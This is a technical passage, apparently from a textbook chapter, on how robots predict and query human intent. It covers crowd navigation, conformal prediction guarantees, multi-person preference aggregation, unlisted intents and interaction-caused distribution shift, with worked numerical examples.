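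This is a small version of the "freezing robot" problem that Trautman and Krause described in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). When a scene is complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, although a safe one usually exists, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Overly cautious predictions may be part of the cause. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that the predicted paths of nearby people can together block every movement open to the robot.

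More accurate predictions help only while the crowd is sparse. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where each person will walk. If several people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go around the whole group. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

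Trautman answered that the people in the row would normally make room for a robot, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't use the gap they would open. He therefore built a model that predicts the paths of the robot and the people together and gives a low probability to combinations in which they come too close. The robot then follows its own path from a likely combination.

He tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall, with crowds approaching one person per square metre. The best version of the joint model performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Another common method, which reacts to nearby obstacles without predicting cooperation, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

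This is strong evidence that people's willingness to make room matters in a crowd. But all the runs took place in one dining hall more than a decade ago, and Trautman's comparison didn't include planners that use today's learned predictors. The size of the advantage may differ with those.

Relying on people to yield is also risky. Lo, Alkoby and Stone point out in *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces* that engineers usually train joint models on people walking among other people. These models fail when people behave differently around robots. A person who would step aside for another pedestrian may stop to look at a robot or expect it to stop.

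Lo and colleagues propose a compromise. Their robot simulates how everyone might move at the same time, so it can approach a crowd that is likely to open up. It plans for the worst case only when a mistake would seriously affect the outcome. In simulation, the robot had no collisions with several types of pedestrian, including types that its predictor did not account for. The researchers counted the robot as safe if it kept a minimum distance from people whenever it moved faster than a critical speed, so a slow robot could still come close to someone.

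A blocked robot can also ask people to move. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier simulations in which a robot asked for help to enter a room and asked two people in conversation for permission to pass between them. A request such as "May I come through?" is meant to change what a person intends to do, so the robot has to discard its earlier prediction for anyone who agrees. With RCIP, the robot instead asks questions such as "Which hallway are you taking?" to learn what the person already intends.

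### Whose answer matters

When the robot is unsure about several people, it should ask only those whose answers could change its action. Suppose Ana will take the first hallway, Ben will take the second or third, and Cara will take the fourth or fifth. The robot still prefers the third hallway, followed by the second. It should take the third unless Ben does, in which case it should take the second. Cara's answer makes no difference, so the robot needs to ask only Ben.

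Whether a robot needs to ask one person can depend on another person's answer. Suppose Ana may take the first or third hallway, and Ben may take the third or fifth. The robot can use the third hallway only if neither of them takes it. Otherwise, it takes the second. If Ana says she is taking the third, the robot no longer needs to ask Ben.

It therefore makes sense to start with the person whose answer is more likely to make a second question unnecessary. If Ana has a 60% chance of taking the third hallway and Ben has a 35% chance, the robot needs 1.4 questions on average if it asks Ana first and 1.65 if it asks Ben first. The guarantee still holds when the robot asks one person at a time, as long as every true intent is in its set, the answers are truthful and nobody changes their mind before the robot has finished asking.

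#### The cost of an interruption

Asking the fewest questions doesn't always cause the least disruption. Suppose Ana is on the phone and would lose the equivalent of 20 seconds if interrupted, while Ben is idle and would lose only 5. The average total loss is 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 22 seconds if the robot asks Ana first, and 5 + 0.65 × 20 = 18 seconds if it asks Ben first. The robot should now ask Ben first, even though this means more questions on average.

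Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, give a more general account of these burdens. They judge a robot by comparing what happens with it to what would have happened without it. The robot is useful if it saves people effort or helps them achieve more. It counts against the robot if people have to answer its questions, teach it, supervise it or work around it when it gets in the way.

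The burden on users is hard to quantify because, as Patel and Chernova note, it varies with the person, the situation and what the robot is doing at the time. Existing methods can estimate whether someone is interruptible, but that covers only part of the burden. In their own experiments, Patel and Chernova assume that most actions burden the user equally. An engineer would therefore need to check estimates like the 20 seconds for Ana and 5 seconds for Ben with real users.

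RCIP's help rate doesn't reflect these differences, because it gives equal weight to every encounter in which the robot asks a question. An engineer can replace it with a burden score that ranges from 0 for no interruption to 1 for the worst acceptable one. The Hoeffding test also works for scores between 0 and 1, so the user could limit the average burden instead of the number of encounters with questions.

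### What happens when a robot asks strangers

The RCIP experiments assumed that the person would always answer, but in a public place most people have no connection with the robot and no reason to help it. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how passers-by on a university campus in Sydney respond to a robot that needs help.

Their robot looked like a small delivery vehicle and carried an "on delivery" sign. It stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it, as if unsure whether it was safe to continue. A pair of lenses on top then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help, and could reply by speaking. Two researchers secretly controlled the robot and its replies.

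In 15.5 hours at three locations, individuals helped the robot 12 times and groups helped it 17 times, or about once every 32 minutes overall. Yu and colleagues' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,200 people walked past, so the robot received help about once for every 455 passers-by. Both rates are rough because the team estimated the traffic from 15 minutes of video at each location, and the deployment time includes interviews and pauses between tests.

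The busiest path had 28 passers-by a minute and produced 1.8 helping events an hour, while a quieter pavement with 7 passers-by a minute produced 2.2. People at the two sites may have differed in other ways, but an engineer can't assume that a robot will get an answer sooner in a crowd.

To find out why so few helped, the team interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood it was in difficulty but still left. Five of them thought they shouldn't interfere with someone else's property, and three didn't feel qualified to help.

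The team added a waving flag and later a two-note beep. The beep made more people look, but neither addition significantly increased the number who helped. Some people thought the flag was a greeting and the beep was a warning to keep away. Seeing or talking to other people had a clearer effect. One passer-by changed course after seeing a group look through the lenses, and a hesitant group joined in after talking to another group. A second answer may therefore be easier to get than a first, although people who watch each other are also less likely to answer independently.

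Speaking directly to people may work better. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Weiss and colleagues, in which a robot asked passers-by aloud for directions and got them in 36 of about 100 interactions. They contrast this with their own study, where they say only two of the 29 people who looked through the robot's lenses dropped out. That figure is doubtful, because they also report that all 29 events were cases of help and that the helpers in two of them didn't use the lenses. The comparison is also uneven, because Weiss and colleagues counted everyone the robot approached, while Yu and colleagues counted only people who had already chosen to engage.

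For a robot that needs an answer before it reaches a hallway, the share of people who answer when approached is the more useful number. Even if it got an answer 36% of the time, a robot that had to ask one question in 61% of scenes would be left without an answer in 39% of all scenes. It would then need a safe fallback, such as waiting, and the engineer would have to count the resulting delays. Another drawback is that participants in an earlier laboratory study by members of the same team found speaking aloud impolite.

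The questions in these studies were also easier in that the robot could ask whoever had time. Anyone nearby can judge whether a puddle is safe, for example. But when a question is about a person's own intent, such as which hallway Ben will take, only that person knows the answer, so the robot can't ask someone more helpful if he doesn't reply.

Even willing helpers didn't always do what the robot had asked. In 23 cases, people told it what to do, usually to keep going. Four people cleared the path, and two pushed the robot forward. A planner that expects people to choose from a numbered list would have to recognise that the situation had changed. Yu and colleagues also warn that bystanders may give unreliable help and that companies could come to depend on their unpaid work.

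### When answers or wishes conflict

Two people may give different answers to the same factual question, such as whether the puddle is safe. If they are equally reliable and answer independently, the robot is as uncertain as it was before it asked. It can ask a third person or take the cautious option. Two friends who repeat each other's answer should count as little more than one source.

Conflicting wishes are harder to handle, because people can want different things without anyone being mistaken. Suppose three housemates want a robot to choose where to keep a shared toolbox, and each divides one point among three rooms according to how much they like each room.

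| | Hall | Kitchen | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The hall has the highest total, but the kitchen is best for whoever is worst off. RCIP doesn't provide a way to choose between them, because it calibrates the robot to find the right action, and here no action is right until someone chooses a rule for weighing the housemates' preferences.

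An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it doesn't know at the start. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several people with different goals. The designer uses a welfare function to combine these goals into one score, such as the total of everyone's payoffs or the lowest payoff, and the robot tries to maximise that score.

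Research on the one-person version has since moved to much larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of goals, but its game still has one human and one assistant. Larger models of that kind don't show how to weigh one person's goals against another's.

A robot working with one person shares that person's goal, but with several people its goal is the best outcome for the group. Each person may want the best outcome for themselves, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their preferences. If the robot chooses the room with the highest total, Cara can exaggerate by giving the kitchen all of her points. The kitchen's total then rises from 0.9 to 1.6, the robot chooses it over the hall, and Cara gets a room that she values at 0.3 instead of one that she values at 0.

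Changing the formula can't fully remove this problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about rules that give each person a best answer whatever the others say. When people care mainly about what the robot does afterwards, any such rule that involves no random choice must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. In a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that making people act on their stated preferences can reduce the incentive to misreport, but it doesn't always remove it.

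The exception for two outcomes is useful when merging has left the robot with only two possible actions. The robot can then ask people to vote, and nobody gains by voting against their real preference. It has to choose the two actions before it hears any answers, or people could influence which ones it chooses. Voting also ignores how strongly people feel, so two people with a slight preference can outvote one who would be seriously inconvenienced.

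With more than two options, asking for a favourite may not tell the robot enough. Ana and Ben would say "the hall" and Cara would say "the garage", so the robot would never learn that the kitchen is acceptable to all three. The robot could ask for a full ranking instead, but this takes longer and interrupts people more. Fickinger and colleagues consider a robot that can give one person control for a turn and observe what that person chooses. If it does this too rarely, it learns too little about people's preferences, but if it does it too often, it spends most of its time serving individuals instead of the group.

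The people involved often shouldn't have equal influence over what a robot does. Patel and Chernova extend their framework to several users in an appendix, where they suggest that a household robot needs some hierarchy of control or ownership, and that family members, caregivers, doctors and the law may also limit what it does. For example, a caregiver may want an older person to fetch their own cup to stay active, while that person would rather have the robot do it. Patel and Chernova call this an ethical problem and offer no formula for resolving it, but they put fixed legal and ethical constraints above everyone's preferences.

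An engineer can use this order when labelling the calibration scenes. Actions that break a fixed constraint are never correct. If one person has authority over the matter, such as the object's owner, the correct action is the one that person wants. If several people have an equal claim, the correct action follows from a rule they accepted in advance. Each scene then has one correct action, so the calibration procedure can run as before.

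The resulting guarantee covers how often the robot follows the rule, not how often people get what they want. If the housemates chose the rule of maximizing total value and answered honestly, the robot could follow it without error and still give Cara an outcome worth nothing to her every time. The engineer has to record each person's results separately to notice this.

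## Handling intents that are not on the list or cannot be stated

Unlike in the cases so far, a person's intent may in practice not be on the robot's list, or the person may be unable to name it when the robot asks. Suppose a robot is helping someone sort a carrot into one of three bins. The person may want to throw the carrot away because it is rotten, which isn't on the list. They may care about something that lies on a scale, such as how close the arm comes to their hand. They may not have decided yet whether to cook the carrot, or they may change their mind while the arm is moving. Or they may know how they like to be handed things but be unable to describe it.

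These problems break different parts of RCIP. If an intent is unlisted, the right action may not be in the prediction set at any threshold. A preference on a continuous scale can take infinitely many values, so they can't all be listed. If the person is undecided, there is no right answer to record in the calibration set. If they can't describe what they want, the prediction set may be correct, but asking them doesn't help.

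### A floor under the error rate

RCIP's prediction set contains only actions that are best for at least one listed intent. If the person has an unlisted intent that calls for some other action, the set misses the right action whatever the threshold and temperature. If this happens in a share *e* of scenarios, then for every setting

miscoverage ≥ *e*

Some unlisted intents are harmless. A person who wants the carrot "with the things for tonight's soup" may mean the vegetable bin, which the robot can already choose. Only intents that need a new action count towards *e*.

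Suppose *e* is 20% and the user accepts a risk of 15%. Of 400 calibration scenarios, 80 on average will contain an error that the robot can't avoid, but the test allows at most 41. The chance of getting 41 or fewer is less than one in a million, so the calibration almost never finds a valid setting.

This refusal is useful because it comes before the robot has met any users and points to the cause. At a threshold of zero, the robot keeps every listed action and asks about all of them, so even a very poor predictor causes no errors. If calibration fails with no limit on questions, either too many intents are missing from the list or there are too few recordings. If there is a limit on questions, the engineer can count the errors at a threshold of zero to see how many come from intents missing from the list.

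Missing intents can also make calibration fail when *e* is below the risk level. At 10%, the unavoidable errors average 40 out of the 41 allowed, and calibration fails about 40% of the time.

The engineer sees the floor only if the labels are accurate. An assistant who discards recordings that don't fit the list, or files the rotten carrot under "vegetables", removes the evidence that an intent is missing.

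The calibration also cannot detect unlisted intents that appear only after deployment. Suppose nobody in the recordings wanted to throw anything away, but 20% of people do once the robot moves to a canteen. A robot calibrated to a 15% error rate could then fail in up to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 32% of encounters. The robot may not ask more questions either, because softmax divides all the probability among the listed intents, whatever the person is doing. Even without a change of location, an intent that occurs in 0.75% of encounters has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 400 recordings.

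Standard conformal prediction still returns a prediction set when the true label is missing from the recorded data. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where that set can contain only recorded labels. If the probability of a new label exceeds the accepted error rate, coverage is at most one minus that probability. In one of the paper's examples, the next label is new half the time, so a set with a 90% target contains the true label at most 50% of the time.

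### A complete list with an incomplete shortlist

An intent can also be missed when a complete list is cut to a shortlist. In the two-armed sorting task, GPT-4V ranked the 31 possible intents, each a combination of acceptable bins, and then scored only a shortlist. Lidard and colleagues report a shortlist of 20 intents in one part of their appendix and 5 in another.

Which intents are on the shortlist matters more than how many. The robot should use the nearest acceptable bin, so the 31 intents lead to only five actions. If all the bins are at different distances, 16 intents include the nearest bin and so lead the robot there. Another 8 lead to the second nearest, 4 to the third, 2 to the fourth and 1 to the farthest. A shortlist of 20 omits 11 intents, so it always includes some that lead to the nearest bin, but it could omit all 8 that lead to the second nearest. A shortlist of 5 could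 omit all the intents that lead to any one bin, even the nearest.

If no intent on the shortlist leads to the right bin, the error floor applies just as it would if the full list were incomplete. The robot may still ask, but the person won't find their answer among the numbered options. An engineer can prevent this by having the model score the five bins directly, or by making sure the shortlist contains an intent for each bin.

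### Adding an option for everything else

In the one-armed sorting task, GPT-4V could choose one of the three bins or a fourth option, "Not sure", which expresses doubt about which bin is right. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", means that none of the other options is right. A model could give that answer with high confidence, for example when sorting a rotten carrot that belongs in none of the bins.

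The engineer also has to decide what the robot does when "Not sure" gets the highest score. Suppose the bins score 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, "Not sure" scores 0.50, and the threshold is 0.30. No bin passes, so under RCIP's rule for empty sets, the robot would stop and fail the task. Asking would be better, but "Which of the three bins?" wouldn't help with the rotten carrot. The robot would need to ask an open question, such as "Where should this go?", and be able to carry out the answer.

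Xie and colleagues developed a method with a guarantee for this kind of option. Their prediction sets can include a "joker", which stands for every label not in the data. Deciding when to include it is difficult, because the robot always has to ask if the joker is always there and misses every new intent if it never is.

Their solution builds on the Good-Turing estimator, a classical way to estimate the chance that the next animal a biologist finds belongs to a new species. The estimate is the share of past observations whose species appeared only once. If many species have turned up just once, there are probably many more that have not turned up yet. Xie and colleagues adjust this slightly to get a p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new:

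(*M*₁ + 1) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of recordings and *M*₁ is the number of labels that appear exactly once.

Suppose an engineer records 400 encounters, writes down each person's intent freely, and finds 12 intents that appear only once. The p-value is 13/401, or 3.2%. If the user accepts a 15% risk, the engineer can reserve 4% for new intents and calibrate the known ones at 11%. The p-value is below 4%, so the robot can leave out the joker. If 80 intents appeared only once, the p-value would be 20.2%, above the full 15%, and the robot would need the joker in every encounter.

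A second version of the test also uses what the robot observes, counting only the once-seen cases that look at least as ordinary as the current one. If 9 of the 80 do, the p-value falls to 10/401, or 2.5%, and the robot can leave out the joker in this encounter.

This guarantee covers less than RCIP's. In at least 85% of encounters, the set contains either the person's intent or, if that intent is new, the joker. The joker indicates that the robot may need to ask an open question, but doesn't identify what the person wants. The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets, without RCIP's separate limit on the chance of drawing one that gives lower coverage. The method also assumes exchangeability, so it can't account for new wishes that arise because the robot has moved to a canteen.

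### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A robot can sometimes tell from a person's behavior that the person's intent is not on its list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. A person demonstrates the task by guiding the arm. The robot assumes that the person cares about some mix of three things: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop.

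For each possible mix, the robot calculates the cost *C* of a path and assumes the person chooses that path with a probability proportional to exp(−β*C*). The number β describes how closely people follow the assumed preference. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose the lowest-cost path when β is very large. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the preference.

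A simplified example with three possible paths shows why this helps. For someone who wants the cup near the table, paths A, B and C have costs of 0, 1 and 2. For someone who wants it away from the laptop, the costs are 1, 0 and 2. The table gives the probability of each demonstration.

| Path shown | Assumed preference | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near the table | 33% | 67% | 95% |
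| A | Away from the laptop | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| C | Near the table | 33% | 9% | 0.2% |
| C | Away from the laptop | 33% | 9% | 0.2% |

If the person shows path A, the best explanation is that they want the cup near the table and follow this preference closely. If they show path C, both preferences fit best when β is zero, meaning neither explains the choice better than chance. A robot with a fixed β would compare the two preferences only with each other and give each a probability of 50%. It would then ask the person to choose between two preferences they didn't have in mind.

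Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with three demonstrations. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the right preference with a high β. It inferred the same preference from a real person's less exact demonstration, but with a lower β. The third demonstration aimed to keep the cup away from the person's body, and distance from the body wasn't one of the robot's three features. The robot's belief spread over all the preferences at the lowest values of β.

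When β is low for every preference, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could instead ignore an occasional correction and carry on. That seems risky, since a person who pushes a cup away from their body may have a good reason.

The method can also miss an unlisted intent. Bobu and colleagues warn that a person may want something outside the robot's model but behave in a way the model explains fairly well, so the mismatch looks like noise. This happens more often as the model becomes more flexible, and the robot needs more varied input to detect the problem. The tests covered only motion planning with a few features.

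The cut-off for β has no guarantee of its own, but an engineer could calibrate it together with RCIP's threshold and temperature. An encounter would count as an error only if the right action was missing from the set and the robot raised no alarm. Alarms would count towards the help rate. The lowest achievable error rate would then fall from the share of encounters where an unlisted intent needs a new action to the share where that intent also looks too ordinary to raise an alarm.

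### Writing the list during the conversation

Once a robot knows that an intent is missing, it has to find out what the intent is. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write possible goals as the conversation goes on. In a standard assistance game, the person has one fixed goal from a known set, but in their Open-Universe Assistance Games, the person has several goals, which can appear, change and disappear. For example, someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for 12 and then rule out dairy. The assistant's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies.

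Finding the best strategy exactly is intractable because a goal can be any sentence. Ma and colleagues built an approximate method called GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"). After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals, removes those that no longer seem likely, and ranks the rest. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs. The more likely set gains two winning points and the other gains two losing points, while a tie adds fewer points. A set with 6 winning and 2 losing points has an estimated win rate of 75%. The assistant acts on sets with a high and fairly certain win rate, and can talk to the person about the others.

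Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, comparing pairs identified it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate succeeded in 59 to 63% of cases. When a model had to generate 10 candidates itself, with no guarantee that one was correct, comparing pairs succeeded in only 33% of cases. Ranking can't select an answer missing from the candidates, so those omissions set a floor on the error rate. A model that answered the questions directly, without options, was right only 37% of the time.

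In the full tests, GOOD assisted simulated users who wanted groceries, help from a simulated household robot, or computer code. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation history or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per exchange. This does not show that any one version is better in every domain. Language models scored the results, but in a small comparison their scores for actions and shopping carts correlated strongly with those of human judges (0.99 for part of the grocery test and 0.85 for part of the robot test).

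Ma and colleagues don't claim that GOOD is optimal or that its beliefs converge on the right goals, and it doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate. An engineer could add such a guarantee by keeping only the generated goals that pass a calibrated confidence threshold, as KnowNo does for generated plans. The guarantee would set a minimum rate at which the remaining set contains either an acceptable goal or the option "not listed". Someone would have to judge in each calibration scenario whether a generated goal means the same as what the person wanted, and mistakes in those judgements would weaken the guarantee.

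### Replacing the list with a number or a path

A list can sometimes handle a preference that varies continuously. In the household simulation, the robot had to stay at least a metre away from everyone, but real people may want anything from half a metre to two metres. The engineer could list distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres and have the robot round up, so someone who wants 1.2 metres gets 1.5. Only people who want more than 2 metres would get less space than they want, and no one would get more than half a metre extra.

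Rounding works here because extra space is only inconvenient. But when a robot hands over a cup, holding it too high may be as bad as holding it too low. Lists also grow quickly with the number of preferences, and six preferences with four levels each make 4,096 combinations.

The robot can instead predict a number directly, such as how much personal space someone wants, and add a margin based on past errors, as in the example of predicting where someone will stand. For personal space, the error is how much more distance the person wanted than the robot predicted. This method needs no list of intents, and its guarantee covers how often the robot leaves enough space.

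An engineer can also predict the person's path instead of their intent. The predictor in the hallway test already estimates the other car's position up to 100 time steps ahead. The engineer could record the largest position error in each calibration encounter and use these errors to set the width of a region around the predicted path. If the risk level is 15%, the other car would stay inside this region throughout at least 85% of encounters.

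This guarantee covers the car's path regardless of the driver's intent, so the engineer doesn't have to list intents such as stopping for a phone call or turning back. The recordings must still include such encounters about as often as they occur in use. If the robot stays outside the region, the two cars won't collide in the 85% of encounters that the guarantee covers. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the robot does what the person wants, so it is little use for a task such as sorting carrots.

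Path regions can also become very large. If the other car may take either the first or the fifth hallway and the predictor picks the wrong one, its error will be several metres. A margin wide enough to cover such errors would block most of the arena. Lidard and colleagues prefer intents partly because intents capture such different behaviours more naturally than paths do. An engineer can combine the two by predicting a path for each likely hallway and putting a narrower region around each path.

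### People who have not decided

Ma and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked about it, instead of recalling one they already have. A robot's question can therefore influence the answer. If the robot asks, "The second or the fourth?", someone who hasn't chosen a hallway might pick the second, even though they would have taken the fifth if the robot hadn't asked. That person had no true intent before the question, so an engineer can't say whether the robot's prediction was right.

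One solution is to list "undecided" as an intent with its own action. The robot can wait, or do something that will be useful whatever the person decides. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that often does the second, although its simulated workers do have a goal. A worker assembles one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter, without telling the robot which. The robot watches which parts the worker uses and fetches missing ones. It often starts with parts that both types need, and waits for more evidence before fetching parts that only one type needs.

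In one simulated scenario, the worker completed the hotel in all 20 runs. The runs took an average of 344 seconds, 227 of which the worker spent waiting for parts. Some of the wait was probably travel time, but these runs show that a robot that never asks can still make people wait.

The robot can't rely on an old answer if people change their minds. If a driver has a 2% chance of changing hallways at each of the ten steps after answering a question, the answer will be out of date by the end in about 18% of encounters (1 − 0.98¹⁰). RCIP limits this problem by predicting again at every step, and its proof allows for changes between listed intents.

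The engineer still has to record the true intent at every step, which is easy in a simulation because the program chooses the intent. With real people, the engineer may have to infer intent from what each person did next. This mislabels the first steps of someone who started towards one hallway and then changed to another.

### When people can show but not tell

Someone who can't describe the right height for a handover can usually say which of two heights feels better. If each answer rules out half of the remaining heights, four comparisons are enough to find the best of 16. But if each answer is right 90% of the time, all four will be right only 66% of the time.

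RCIP assumes that one answer removes all doubt, which isn't true of a comparison. The robot should treat each choice as another observation, update its scores, and ask again only if more than one action remains in the set. For the guarantee to hold, the calibration recordings must contain these choices, including mistaken ones. The engineer also needs to know which height was right. People who can't state it could move the arm by hand to a position that feels comfortable, which the engineer could record.

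A version of Bobu and colleagues' method also lets a person correct the robot by pushing its arm during a task. The robot estimates which path the person intended, updates its estimate of their preferences, and replans the rest of the movement. It assumes that people prefer to push as little as possible, so it treats a push as a sign that something matters to them. If no known preference explains the push, β is low, as with a demonstration.

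Corrections suit slow robot arms better than cars, which people can't push. A person corrects the robot only after it has started to do the wrong thing, so corrections can't lower the error rate of its first movement. A guarantee for corrections would have to cover a later outcome, such as how often the robot finishes the task correctly after at most two pushes.

#### Reading intent from movement

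People also reveal what they want without trying to. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone system that asks questions in one mode and only watches in the other.

In the first mode, the drone receives a spoken instruction that may be unclear about the target, and the drone may not know which obstacles it can pass. It works out which facts could change its path and asks only about those. Each question carries a penalty of 10 points plus 1 point for each object it mentions, so asking about two obstacles together adds a smaller penalty than asking about them separately. In 25 simulated scenarios, each repeated five times, the drone always succeeded and asked 56.8% fewer questions than a version that asked about everything. A version that never asked succeeded in 71% of simple scenarios and 40% of complex ones.

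In the second mode, a robot and a person share a set of tasks at known locations. Some tasks need both of them, and others need only one. The robot gives each task a score of

exp(−0.3*d* + *c*)

where *d* is the person's distance from the task in metres and *c* runs from 1 if they are heading straight for it to −1 if they are heading directly away. If one task is 4 metres ahead of the person and another is 2 metres behind, the scores are 0.82 and 0.20, so the task ahead gets about 80% of the total. The robot combines this with its previous estimate to smooth out sudden changes. If it has at least 50% confidence in one task, it joins the person when the task needs both of them, and otherwise looks for a different task.

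Fang and colleagues compared this with a robot that always went to the nearest unfinished task, regardless of what the person intended. They ran each method 24 times in simulation, covering four layouts, three patterns of human behaviour and two human operators. The robot that read the person's movements finished in 14.8 seconds on average instead of 19.3, a 23.0% reduction, and the person travelled 17.7% less. In tests with a real drone and a ground vehicle that a person drove remotely, the time fell by 25.4%.

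The robot's top guess matched the person's next completed task 84% of the time in simulation, and 71% of the time when the person's behaviour was deliberately ambiguous. It is unclear how much of the time saved came from these guesses, because the comparison robot lacked both the guesses and the rules for sharing out tasks. A fairer test would give both robots the same rules and replace one robot's guesses with random ones. Only two operators took part, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for other people.

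Fang and colleagues tested the two modes separately. They leave it to future work to build a robot that watches first and asks when its confidence drops. The 50% cut-off would be a natural starting point for such a switch, but the team set it by hand, so an engineer who wanted a limit on errors would have to calibrate it. The robot also can't identify a task that isn't on the list from the person's movement. Each layout had three tasks, and the robot always divided its full confidence among the unfinished ones. If the person walked towards a door just behind one of these tasks, the robot would conclude that they were going to that task.

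## Recalibrating when people react to the robot

RCIP's proof assumes that people won't change how they react to the robot after calibration, but using the calibration result can change how they react.

Suppose a self-driving car shares a car park with pedestrians, and an engineer records how far they stray from their predicted paths. During these recordings the car makes no allowance for prediction errors, so it drives briskly and passes close to people, who step aside. In 90% of encounters, pedestrians stay within 1 metre of their predicted paths, so the engineer sets a 1-metre safety margin.

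With this margin the car slows down and keeps further away. Some pedestrians no longer step aside, and others walk in front of the car because it looks ready to stop. The right margin might now be 0.4 metres, or 1.6, but the engineer measured 1 metre while the car was driving differently. If new recordings give 0.4 metres and the engineer adopts it, the car drives briskly again and people go back to stepping aside.

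This is an *interaction-caused distribution shift*, a change in people's behaviour caused by a change in the robot's. It is harder to fix than the shift between calibrating on weekdays and deploying on a Saturday, where an engineer can simply record on a Saturday. Here the engineer needs recordings to choose a margin, but can't make the right recordings until the margin is chosen.

The data shifts in the car park even though nobody there is being difficult. A pedestrian who politely makes room shifts it just as surely as one who has learned to exploit a cautious car, though the car also needs other defences against pedestrians who exploit it.

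### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues described the general problem in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. For example, a bank uses predictions of who will repay to decide who gets a loan. Having a loan changes people's finances, so the bank's next batch of data depends on its last predictions. The aim is usually to find a stable predictor, one that stays the same when the bank retrains it on the data that results from using it.

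Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study what guarantees hold for prediction sets at such a stable point. These guarantees depend on a sensitivity *L*, which measures how much the data change when the predictor changes. Suppose a loan changes a person's chance of repaying by 20 percentage points, and each hundredth of the credit score range contains at most 3% of applicants. Moving the cut-off score by a hundredth of the range then changes the data by at most 0.2 × 3% = 0.6%, so *L* is 0.006 / 0.01 = 0.6.

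When the sensitivity *L* is below 1, coverage at the stable point is achievable, but the number of recordings needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)². A sensitivity of 0.5 requires about 4 times as many recordings as a sensitivity of 0, and 0.9 requires about 100 times as many. When *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment unless its sets always include every possible outcome.

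A pedestrian crossing illustrates the argument behind that limit. Suppose a predictor estimates the share of people who will cross, and the real share is always one percentage point higher than the prediction. If it predicts 50%, then 51% cross. After retraining on that result, it predicts 51%, and 52% cross. The figure keeps rising with retraining until it settles at 99%. In another town, where the real share is always one point lower than the prediction, retraining takes the figure down to 1%.

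The two towns differ by at most two points at any prediction, so a few hundred recordings can't reliably tell them apart. But at the stable point, almost everyone crosses in one town and almost nobody does in the other. A prediction set that has to be right in both towns must include "cross" and "wait", so it doesn't help a car decide what to do. More data would distinguish these two towns, but a smaller nudge would then cause the same problem. This is a worst case, so some strongly reactive crowds may still be easy to calibrate for.

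### Repeating the cycle until it settles

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) apply this idea to robots that plan paths among other moving agents, with a method called iterative conformal prediction.

1. The robot drives with its current margin, which is zero at the start, and the engineer records a batch of encounters.
2. The engineer finds the largest prediction error in each encounter and calculates a new margin from these errors, as in the example with 19 errors.
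3. The engineer blends the new margin with the old one, gives it to the robot and starts again, stopping when the margin hardly changes.

In practice there is one margin for each of ten look-ahead times, from a tenth of a second to a full second, because predictions get worse further ahead.

Whether the cycle settles depends on two sensitivities. The planner's sensitivity is how much the encounters change when the margin changes. The calibration's sensitivity is how much the measured margin changes when the encounters change. Binny and Dixit prove that if their product is below 1, the cycle converges to a single stable distribution of encounters from any starting point. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that distribution by at most this product.

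Suppose the stable margin is 2 metres and the car starts with 1.5. In the car park, a larger margin leaves pedestrians undisturbed and makes them easier to predict, so the next measured margin is smaller. With a product of 0.5, a margin of *r* might lead to a measured margin of 3 − 0.5*r*. With a product of 1.2, it might lead to 4.4 − 1.2*r*. Both formulas give 2 metres when *r* is 2.

| Round | Margin with a product of 0.5 (metres) | Margin with a product of 1.2 (metres) |
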